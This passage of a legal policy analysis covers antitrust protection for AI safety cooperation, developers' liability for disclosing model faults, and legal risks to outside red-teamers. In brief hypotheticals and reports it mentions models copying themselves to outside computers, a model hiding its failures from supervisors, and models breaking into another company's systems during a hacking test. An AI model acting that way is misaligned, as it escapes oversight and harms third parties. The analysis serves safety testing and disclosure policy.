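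The plaintiffs, however, would have to show that the pause harmed them, perhaps by proving that they would otherwise have had better models sooner. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar claim by consumers who said that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines to choose from.

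A narrower restriction might qualify for a letter. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is a necessary part of a legitimate project. For example, A and B could agree that if their joint test shows a model copying itself to outside computers, the model's owner will wait two weeks before releasing it so that both safety teams can study how it escaped. The delay would be short and would serve the test. An agreement to stop all training for six months would not be part of a larger project, and the Division would be much less likely to approve it.

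### The inquiry into new guidelines

In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked whether to replace their withdrawn guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Just Security lists several respondents who wanted guidance on AI security, including RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute. Individual scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center also asked for it. Several of these organisations usually favour less regulation, so the demand extends well beyond AI safety groups.

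The respondents and other commentators have proposed several forms of guidance. The agencies could add a section on AI to new general guidelines, or publish a separate statement modelled on the one from 2014. ICLE wants new safe harbours for cooperation generally. Felstead wants the agencies to restore and update the old guidelines and add an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research.

A safe harbour based on market share would probably not help two leading developers, because their combined share might well exceed the old 20 percent limit. The old zone for research might suit them better, but if all the main laboratories joined a single safety project, there might not be three independent efforts left outside it. A safe harbour for safety work would therefore have to depend on what companies share and who sees it, as in the 2014 statement.

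### The dispute over a waiver

The question became a public argument on September 12, when Amodei published the essay calling on the industry to slow down. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Under the proposal, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and possibly on limits to computing power for training.

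OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", the Associated Press reports. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks seemed to concern safety work rather than a broader agreement to slow down.

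FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was the first senior official in the Trump administration to respond in public. Speaking for himself at Georgetown University, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express. Regulation raises the cost of entering a market, and an exemption lets the companies already there cooperate. Ferguson called the combination "moat-digging". But he had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines, as Felstead points out, so his suspicion of an exemption may not extend to guidance.

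Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that existing laws cover dangerous or defective AI products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Mondaq interprets Kanter's remarks as distinguishing lawful exchanges of threat data from an exemption that could protect a cartel.

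The Division's current head, Stanley Woodward, was the most accommodating. He offered to meet with the laboratories and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. Bloomberg reported on September 21 that the Justice Department was weighing updated guidance on AI safety. Woodward may not finish that work himself, because President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Division.

Smaller companies had a different worry. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the companies' request a ruse. The scope of the request is also disputed. Amodei asked for a limited waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and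 regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different kinds of cooperation. Kanter was talking about sharing threat data, and OpenAI about safety discussions that it already considered legal. They are probably right that companies need no exemption for either. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate on limits to development, and companies that did so would have good reason to expect a lawsuit under existing law.

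The word "waiver" is also misleading. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it has no general power to suspend the Sherman Act, so a waiver from the department alone would only be guidance.

### Protection by statute

Congress has already protected some kinds of joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which it passed in 1984 and extended to joint production in 1993. Supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, even in suits under state antitrust law. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins a case over the notified conduct recovers only actual losses instead of triple that amount.

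A and B's test would probably qualify, since the act covers experiments, the testing of prototypes and the exchange of research information. In the earlier example, a private suit cost them $300 million on average, with a 30 percent chance of a $900 million award. Under the act, the award falls to $300 million and the average cost to $120 million. When publicity raised the chance of a private suit to 8 percent, their test was worth nothing even with a favourable letter. If they also filed under the act, it would be worth about $14 million.

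The filing is also much easier than a business review. A and B wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the published notice would name them and describe their plans only in general terms.

The act has two large gaps. It suits companies with a written contract, and Just Security argues that this leaves out much urgent work, in which a researcher at one laboratory needs to call a counterpart at another. It also excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so it does not protect a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a public, time-limited process.

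In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would fill both gaps. The bill lists six security risks, including theft or distillation by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model and dangerous self-improvement.

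Companies could share information about these risks and help each other address them without breaking antitrust law, provided they acted in good faith and solely for that purpose. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release. Before a delay, they would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need approval. The notice would stay out of the public record, unlike a request for a business review letter.

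The protection would be limited because a company would have to prove its good faith and its purpose in court. The bill defines a purpose as exclusive if any other purpose is insubstantial. Suppose company A is behind company B, and the two agree to a three-month delay over a weapons risk, which also gives A time to catch up. If a jury decided that catching up was a substantial part of A's motive, A would lose the exemption and could owe triple damages. Even an innocent company might have to hand over its emails and go to trial before it could prove its purpose.

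The list of risks also leaves out much ordinary safety work, such as tests for the sycophancy that the 2025 joint evaluation found. The bill's exemption for information sharing excludes boycotts. Companies could tell one another about accounts used to distill their models, but a joint decision to block those accounts might fall outside that part of the exemption.

Finally, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. An administration that believed a pause would help Chinese laboratories catch up could use this power against the companies, even if they had acted in good faith.

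| Kind of cooperation | Guidance | NCRPA, in force | Schiff–Banks bill, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | A policy statement would suit it well | Helps if the companies have a written venture | Exempt, if the data concerns a listed risk |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | A letter would suit it well | Rule of reason, and single damages after notice | Exempt for tests of listed risks only |
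| Common release standards | A letter could approve an open, voluntary process | Can protect a standards body, but not its members | Promises to hold back a model need advance notice |
| Agreed slowing of development | Little protection against private suits | Excluded | Exempt after notice, if the exclusive purpose is to reduce a listed risk |

The bill's future is uncertain. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate failed in July to start debate on its version of the defence bill. In September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the defence bill included the Schiff–Banks proposal. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the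 start of December. If the exemption does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The president already has a power closer to Amodei's waiver. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims for carrying it out. The Attorney General must first find that the agreement serves national defence and that no less restrictive method would work. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has authorised such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy. An agreement on AI safety might qualify if the government treated loss of control over AI as a defence problem. But the government would have to start the process, and the companies would ordinarily have to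 meet in public.

### Guidance or an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 preferred guidance to an exemption. The Chamber quoted seven replies anonymously. The group was small and the Chamber chose its members, so their views cannot show what antitrust lawyers in general think, but their reasons deserve testing.

One reason was that, as a contributor wrote, industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The engineers and the steel makers are examples. This history is a strong argument against a broad exemption, and it supports Gomez's objection to rules that the leading laboratories write for themselves. It is a weaker argument against a law on threat data, because a list of fake accounts seems unlikely to keep Cohere out of the market.

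Another contributor worried that guidance might go wrong if it invited officials to accept less competition in exchange for more safety. The Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* may forbid that tradeoff, and the agencies have no special skill in judging AI risks. Guidance on joint testing can avoid the problem by treating safer models as better products. Guidance on a pause could not easily do so, because a pause is meant to reduce output for a time.

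Guidance has been slow to arrive, although one panellist reasonably argued that it is easier to update than a statute. The agencies asked for comments in February, and ten months later they had apparently published nothing on AI safety. One contributor asked for "prompt (!) responses" to requests for letters. Another supported a letter but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

Supporters of legislation answer that guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. They point out that Congress passed a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat data in December 2015, only 20 months after the agencies' statement, because companies were still unsure. Just Security concedes that the statute may have changed little about what was legal but argues that it made companies far more certain. People who helped develop the Schiff–Banks bill wrote the article,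 so it is not neutral, but Meserole's testimony suggests that AI companies are behaving much as other companies did before 2014.

Statutes can lapse too. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has already extended the 2015 law past its original end date and that it will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House has voted to extend it to 2035 in its version of the same defence bill.

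The right choice depends on the kind of cooperation. For A and B's joint test, most of the antitrust risk comes from the Justice Department, so a letter and a filing under the NCRPA would remove most of it without a new law. For threat data, a policy statement would probably be enough to start with, because a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm, though a statute would help companies whose lawyers remain nervous. For an agreed slowdown, guidance would leave the largest risk in place, and companies would need Congress to pass a statute.

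Congress could regulate AI directly instead of granting an exemption. One of the Chamber's contributors preferred this approach, arguing that developers' own incentives do not protect the public. Felstead explains that it would also solve the antitrust problem. If a statute required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with one another. Ferguson's objection to regulation would remain, since small developers might find the rule harder to meet than Anthropic or OpenAI would, but the largest companies would have no exemption to abuse.

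## Guidance on safety disclosures and outside testing

Even full antitrust protection would only free A and B to talk to each other. Telling customers, the government or the public about a fault carries separate legal risks. For example, B's testers might find that A's model sometimes hides its failures from the people supervising it. A could warn its customers, report the fault to an agency or publish the finding, but its lawyers have reasons to prefer that it quietly retrain the model.

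### Why a developer may keep quiet

In an American court, a plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it. If a developer publishes a finding that its model hides errors, and a customer later loses money because the model hid one, the customer's lawyer can show the jury the report as evidence that the developer knew. Federal evidence rules offer only partial protection. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the original product was defective, because the drafters did not want to discourage repairs. But most courts do not extend that protection to the company's investigation of what went wrong.

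Some companies therefore worry about writing anything down. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. A developer that routinely tests every model would have the same trouble keeping its results confidential.

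A disclosure can also cast doubt on a developer's earlier statements. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it. Suppose a developer said in March that its model reports its failures reliably, and had good tests to support that. A contrary finding in June would give the FTC a reason to examine the March tests, but it would not make the March claim deceptive. The developer could not honestly repeat the claim in July. Securities law works similarly, because a fraud claim depends largely on what executives knew when they made a statement. Congress has protected some corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in an initial public offering, when a developer would describe its risks to the public in the most detail.

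The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction, so A might run less risk by publishing its finding in full than by emailing it to six chosen researchers abroad. But under separate rules on military technology and nuclear-weapons information, publication can itself be an offence, so a developer should not publish a transcript in which its model explains how to build a warhead.

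Suppose developer A has found a fault in its model and is deciding whether to publish the finding. With invented figures, A might put the chance of a lawsuit after publication at 20 percent and the average loss at $50 million, for an expected cost of $10 million. If it stays silent, there might be a 5 percent chance that the fault hurts someone and the internal report comes out, with an average loss of $160 million because A hid what it knew, for an expected cost of $8 million. A therefore expects to save $2 million by staying silent, and its customers keep using a model with a fault they don't know about. If guidance cut the chance of a lawsuit after publication to 14 percent, the expected cost of publishing would fall to $7 million, and A would do better to publish.

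Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that openness already lowers the liability of responsible developers. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its legal exposure. That is plausible for records that show care, but may not hold for a report of a serious fault that the company has not yet fixed. The law also caps a nuclear operator's liability, but not a frontier developer's.

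Agencies could reduce some of these risks on their own authority.

| Risk | What an agency could do by guidance | What would take a statute or a court |
|---|---|---|
| A plaintiff uses the report as an admission | State that a report is not an admission of fault | Keep the report out of evidence |
| The report makes earlier safety claims look deceptive | Promise not to penalise a prompt correction of an honest claim | Stop suits by states and consumers |
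| Investors sue over earlier statements | Explain what the SEC expects companies to disclose | Stop suits by investors |
| The report contains controlled technology | Explain which test results need a licence, and answer written questions | Change the criminal offences |
| A company sues an outside tester | Encourage companies to give permission | Bar the suit |

Medical device reporting rules illustrate the difference between the two columns. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about injuries their devices may have caused, and an FDA regulation allows them to deny that such a report is an admission. A judge can still let a plaintiff show the report to a jury. Congress went further for hospital reports, barring private litigants from using them at all unless the hospital knew the information was false.

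### What SB 53 and the 2015 information-sharing act protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The largest developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These prohibitions do not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

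A developer's claim has to be both honest and reasonable. If A's executives believed the March claim but had not read their own engineers' test results, the claim would be honest but probably unreasonable.

The exception also covers only SB 53's own prohibition. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on the state's unfair-competition statute, which does not require proof of intent. An exception from one penalty probably falls short of the clear permission that statute's safe harbour requires, although a developer could argue that a statement covered by SB 53's exception cannot be unfair. The exception does not bind the FTC or private plaintiffs.

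SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records requests. A model that deceives its developer can count as an incident, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. A developer would therefore have no duty to report deception that an outside tester found this way, even though such a finding can reveal a problem before it causes harm.

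The California office may accept a federal reporting scheme in place of the state's own, even if that scheme consists only of guidance. If a federal agency published a sound reporting standard for AI incidents, the state could let developers satisfy its law by following that standard.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers much stronger protection for a narrower subject. When a company shares signs of a cyberattack in the way the act prescribes, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing. Federal and state regulators may not use the shared information to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities, and the company does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing it.

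The act concerns threats to computer systems. A developer could use it to share the network addresses of people who tried to steal a model. The developer probably could not use it to share a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to poison someone, because nobody is attacking a computer, and certainly could not use it to report that its model hides failures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* points out that the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement has a similar limit.

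The act lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it about six weeks later. It is next due to expire on December 11. Information that companies share before then stays protected, so the uncertainty mostly affects decisions about what to share later.

### Outside testers and the hacking statute

Developers also learn about faults from academics, journalists and security researchers who test models without being asked. These testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, a practice they call red teaming. They face legal risks that a company's own staff do not, including liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

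In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy, in chapter *9-48.000* of the Justice Manual, covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that class of machines or services safer. It does not cover someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep it quiet.

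The same chapter also bars prosecutors from treating a breach of a public website's terms of service as hacking. This protection is less well known but probably matters more for AI testing. For example, a researcher might open a chatbot account and use forbidden prompts to test whether the model gives worse medical advice to women. She has access to her own account, and the department will not charge her for breaking the contract, whatever her purpose. She would probably win in court anyway. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search had not broken the Act, though it left open whether a contract could ever set the limits of access.

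Her position changes if the company tells her in writing to stay off its service. From then on, the department regards her access as unauthorised, so she would need the exception for security research. A study of medical advice is unlikely to qualify. Testers now look for bias, toxic content and misinformation as well as security flaws, but the policy covers only security. HackerOne (2024), a company that connects businesses with freelance security testers, warned the government about this gap.

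Federal prosecutors must follow the Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and consult the department's computer-crime specialists before they charge anyone. But the chapter containing the policy ends with the usual disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights, and Krebs on Security reported that lawyers still advised researchers to be careful. Entrapment by estoppel would be an uncertain defence, because the department promised to decline cases but never declared the research lawful. The policy also has no effect on civil suits under the Act or on state computer-crime laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*. An AI company could therefore sue a tester whose findings it disliked, if it could show at least $5,000 of losses in a year.

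The Justice Department has talked about extending the policy to AI. In 2024 it wrote to the Copyright Office in support of legal protection for AI research, and Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that the department was updating its advice to companies on handling reports from outside researchers. No new charging policy seems to have followed, and the chapter is still dated May 2022. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne began writing its own rules for the industry in 2026 because the department had offered nothing further.

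The policy also fits badly when a developer loses control of its own test. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was not looking for flaws in Hugging Face's computers, and could say it never meant to access them. Prosecutors would then have to decide whether the test was "designed to avoid any harm", and the department has published nothing on how well a developer must contain a model it is teaching or asking to hack.

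### The ban on bypassing technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of copy protection on films and software, but the law might also cover bypassing a chatbot's safety filters, since a chatbot runs on software. A company can claim between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act of bypassing. If each prompt counted as an act, a tester who sent 10,000 of them could in theory owe between $2 million and $25 million.

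Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner asked for another for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. HackerOne, academic researchers and the industry group Hacking Policy Council supported the request, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office has to consult, also supported it.

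The Office rejected the request because it thought the researchers did not need an exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) goes through the methods they described:

- Some researchers open a new account after the company bans the old one. Most trial courts have held that a person who enters a valid password has not bypassed the password system, even if the company did not want that person to have one.
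- Others spread out their requests to stay under a usage limit, or send them from changing network addresses. A usage limit requires people to wait. It does not require them to supply anything to get in, so it is not an access control in the sense of the statute.
- "Jailbreak" prompts coax a model into answers that its developer has tried to block. The Office observed that an almost infinite variety of prompts get past the filters, and that the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

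This reasoning is guidance, since the Office has no power to decide lawsuits. A judge would give it Skidmore weight, and it is thorough enough to deserve some. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks testers who receive threats under section 1201 may now have grounds to call them baseless. An exemption would have protected testers better, because courts have to apply one. The Office also warned that breaking into a login system could still violate section 1201, and the Center thinks defeating encryption for purposes other than security could too.

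The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* announces that the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. The exemption for security research would then last until October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has sorted them into ten classes. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7. That evidence will probably need to name specific studies that section 1201 has stopped, because the Office complained in the last round that nobody had named any.

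### Promises from the companies

The Office thought research had stopped because companies control their own platforms and can ban users. One group of researchers left Baidu's chatbot out of their main study because repeated jailbreak attempts got their accounts suspended. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned an artist who had shown that it reproduced copyrighted images, then banned two more accounts he opened to finish the work and kept his subscription fees.

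*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies voluntarily offer outside testers two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also stop suspending their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, and anyone the company suspended could appeal. Longpre and colleagues based the proposal partly on their own experience as testers. They argued that existing access programmes were a poor substitute because companies choose who takes part and provide too little funding.

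Longpre and many of the same researchers went further in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of other flaws as well as security holes, and a central body to pass reports between developers. The central body matters because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who reports it to one company has usually warned only that company.

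A company's promise not to take legal action can protect a tester better than an agency's. The company is the most likely plaintiff, so its promise removes the lawsuit the tester fears most. Its consent also helps protect the tester from federal and state prosecution, because access with the owner's permission is not unauthorised. If a company advertised a safe harbour and then sued people who relied on it, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

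The response has been partial. Companies that adopt HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor promise not to take legal action over covered research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic keep tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, although researchers can apply to a separate programme on safety and misuse. Anthropic's policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability it accepts reports about. It also asks researchers not to publish without giving notice, which Anthropic says is only to coordinate timing. Because the policy is about vulnerabilities, it would do little for someone studying bias.

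### Tests for child sexual abuse material

Federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess sexual images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones, and it contains no exception for research. A developer that asks its own image model for such a picture to check that the model refuses therefore commits the offence if the model produces one, even when the test runs on the developer's own computers. Companies can instead test separately whether a model will generate nudity and whether it will generate images of children, but they then have to guess whether it would combine the two.

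The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute careful testers, as it did for security researchers, but few company lawyers would rely on that promise. States have their own criminal laws against child sexual abuse images, and the federal offences have no limitation period, so a prosecutor could still bring charges 20 years from now if the policy changed.

British law is just as strict about making child sexual abuse images, and the government chose to change the statute. In November 2025 it announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection charities as authorised testers. One likely candidate is the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such images online and has them removed. Testing by a designated tester who kept to the conditions would no longer be a crime, so the tester would not have to rely on prosecutors'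 restraint. Researchers whom ministers had not designated would get no protection, but most people would probably accept that limit for material this harmful.

### How pilots report their mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

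The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of aviation mistakes in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the job. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System now accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender with questions. They then return the part of the form with the sender's name, stamped as proof of the date, and keep no copy of it. The rest goes into a public database without identifying details. If a report describes an urgent danger, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, both with names attached.

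The FAA's central promise, in 14 CFR 91.25, is that it will not use a report to NASA, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Because the promise is in a regulation, the *Accardi* principle applies, and the FAA would have to go through notice and comment to withdraw it.

The FAA makes a more generous promise in an advisory circular, which is only policy. When it learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and the first the FAA has found in five years, and it must not have involved a crime or accident or shown that the pilot was incompetent.

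The government has enforced those conditions. In 1979 the captain of a Western Airlines jet landed at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. He reported the mistake to NASA, but the government still suspended his licence for 60 days because he had been reckless, and a federal appeals court agreed in *Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982). The judges explained that someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who balances the cup on the edge of a table has not.

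NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and about 100,000 a year recently. The number shows that people trust the system, but it does not measure how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary and the protection attracts reports from people who fear that the FAA has already noticed their mistakes.

An AI version would face problems that aviation does not. Only the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so its promise removes most of what a pilot fears. A developer also fears attorneys general, customers and investors, and no federal agency can make promises on their behalf. Anonymity also protects pilots from people outside the FAA, since a lawyer cannot question a witness if nobody kept the witness's name. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with tens of thousands of airline pilots, and a detailed account of a model's behaviour might identify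 its maker. The receiving body could hold reports for several months and publish them in groups, though that would delay the warning.

The FAA's separate programme for airlines is closer to a developer's situation. If an airline reports its own violation before the FAA discovers it, stops the conduct and agrees to a lasting fix, it normally receives a letter instead of a fine. This programme is also policy, but Congress has allowed the FAA to withhold information that airlines volunteer when it answers public-records requests.

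### What an AI disclosure policy statement would need

The FTC and the Justice Department could issue a joint statement modeled on the FAA's approach. They would need to define reports to include deception, bias and dangerous advice as well as security flaws, whether the developer, a rival or an outsider found the fault. Like the FAA, they should exclude crimes and cases in which someone has already been hurt. They should also set a deadline for reporting, so that a company cannot withhold a finding until the day before a newspaper publishes it.

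A body that does not bring cases should receive the reports. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests unreleased models and knows the companies, but it belongs to the same department as the export-control office. The statement would therefore have to specify that the centre will not pass reports to that office for enforcement. The statement should also provide for a restricted channel for details that could help someone build a weapon.

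The most important promise would be that neither agency will use a report, or anything it learns from one, as evidence against the company that filed it. The agencies should put that promise in their regulations, as the FAA did, so that a court could enforce it. They should also state that reports filed while the promise is in force will stay protected if a later administration withdraws it. The credit for self-reporting in the Justice Department's December memorandum is a weaker incentive, because a company learns how much credit it will get only after it has reported itself.

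The FTC could say that it will not treat an earlier safety claim as deceptive merely because the company later published evidence against it. The company would need to have had a reasonable basis for the claim when it made it, and to correct the claim within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. Without a deadline, a developer could keep advertising a model as reliable for months after reporting that it was not.

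For outside testers, the Justice Department could widen its definition of good-faith research to cover safety flaws in AI systems as well as security flaws. It should say whether an account ban counts as a written order to stay away. It should also describe the containment it expects when developers test models that can hack, since the hardest case under the present policy is a developer that meant no harm but left a model connected to the internet.

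The agencies would have to make clear whom the statement does not bind. If A reported B's finding under the statement, A could expect no FTC action over the report itself. But a customer's lawyer could still demand A's copy of the report and show it to a jury. Only Congress could prevent that in both federal and state courts.

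## United States guidance on deployed AI systems

No US agency appears to have issued a disclosure statement of that kind for AI. The closest is a memorandum of December 3, 2026, in which the Justice Department tells prosecutors how to judge a company's precautions after a crime involving its AI. The memorandum matters most for deployed systems, whose mistakes can harm people who never agreed to take part in a test.

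### The task force behind the December memorandum

The department wrote the memorandum with its Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created on October 13. Blanche chose Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss to lead it. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists the FBI and the Antitrust, Civil, Criminal and National Security Divisions among its members. The task force also took over the staff and open cases of an earlier one that the department had set up in January to challenge state AI laws.

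According to the National Law Review, the new task force organises the department's criminal and civil work on AI, sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends priorities and writes guidance. This could make federal enforcement more consistent, since developers otherwise have to guess how each of the 93 US attorneys might view the same accident. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an investigation and again before they file charges or settle. But Blanche did not clearly give it a veto, and prosecutors can skip the notice in an emergency.

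Woodward also heads the Antitrust Division for now, so A and B would send their request for a business review letter to an official who helps set the department's priorities on AI crime.

### What prosecutors will ask

The department first added questions about AI to its general guidance on compliance programmes in September 2024. Radical Compliance's *Revamped Compliance Program Guidance!* describes the main concerns at the time as how companies used AI and how criminals might use it against them, for example to fake approvals. The December memorandum also covers companies that develop AI.

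The guidance bears on what prosecutors do once they think a company may have committed a crime, but it does not define any crime itself. Under the Department of Justice's charging principles, prosecutors start with no presumption for or against indicting a company and weigh several factors, including the quality of its compliance programme.

Smalley reports that a company should be ready to explain which tools it uses to track risks, what it has authorised its AI to do, and how managers learn about incidents and respond. Prosecutors will also consider whether the company's leaders seem to understand the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to obey the law are not enough to show that a programme works. A developer whose only safeguard was an instruction to its agent not to break into computers would get little credit. It would do better if it also limited the passwords the agent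 could reach, recorded its commands and stopped it when it contacted an unfamiliar network. In the Department of Justice's announcement, Weiss recommended limiting agents' authority, monitoring their effects in real time and welcoming independent testing.

The department also drew on a voluntary accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main content as voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Nobody could sue a company for ignoring the accord itself, but now that prosecutors' instructions include it, a company that signed it and then skipped the audits would have to explain why. A smaller developer that never signed might face the same questions.

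Prosecutors "may credit" a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct, according to Smalley. Detecting the problem early enough to fix and report it is strong evidence that the programme was working. The department did not quantify this credit, but the corporate enforcement policy it adopted in March gives some idea. Mondaq's *Skipping The Conference But Heard Loud And Clear* explains that a company normally avoids prosecution if it reports its own crime, cooperates fully, repairs the damage and has no aggravating factors, such as serious harm. It must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A company that narrowly misses those conditions can usually expect an agreement instead of a prosecution, and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the sentencing range. If that range started at $40 million, the fine would be $10 million to $20 million.

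The March policy does not replace the department's separate antitrust policies. A developer could use it to report an intrusion by its agent, but not an unlawful agreement with a rival.

### When an agent damages another company's systems

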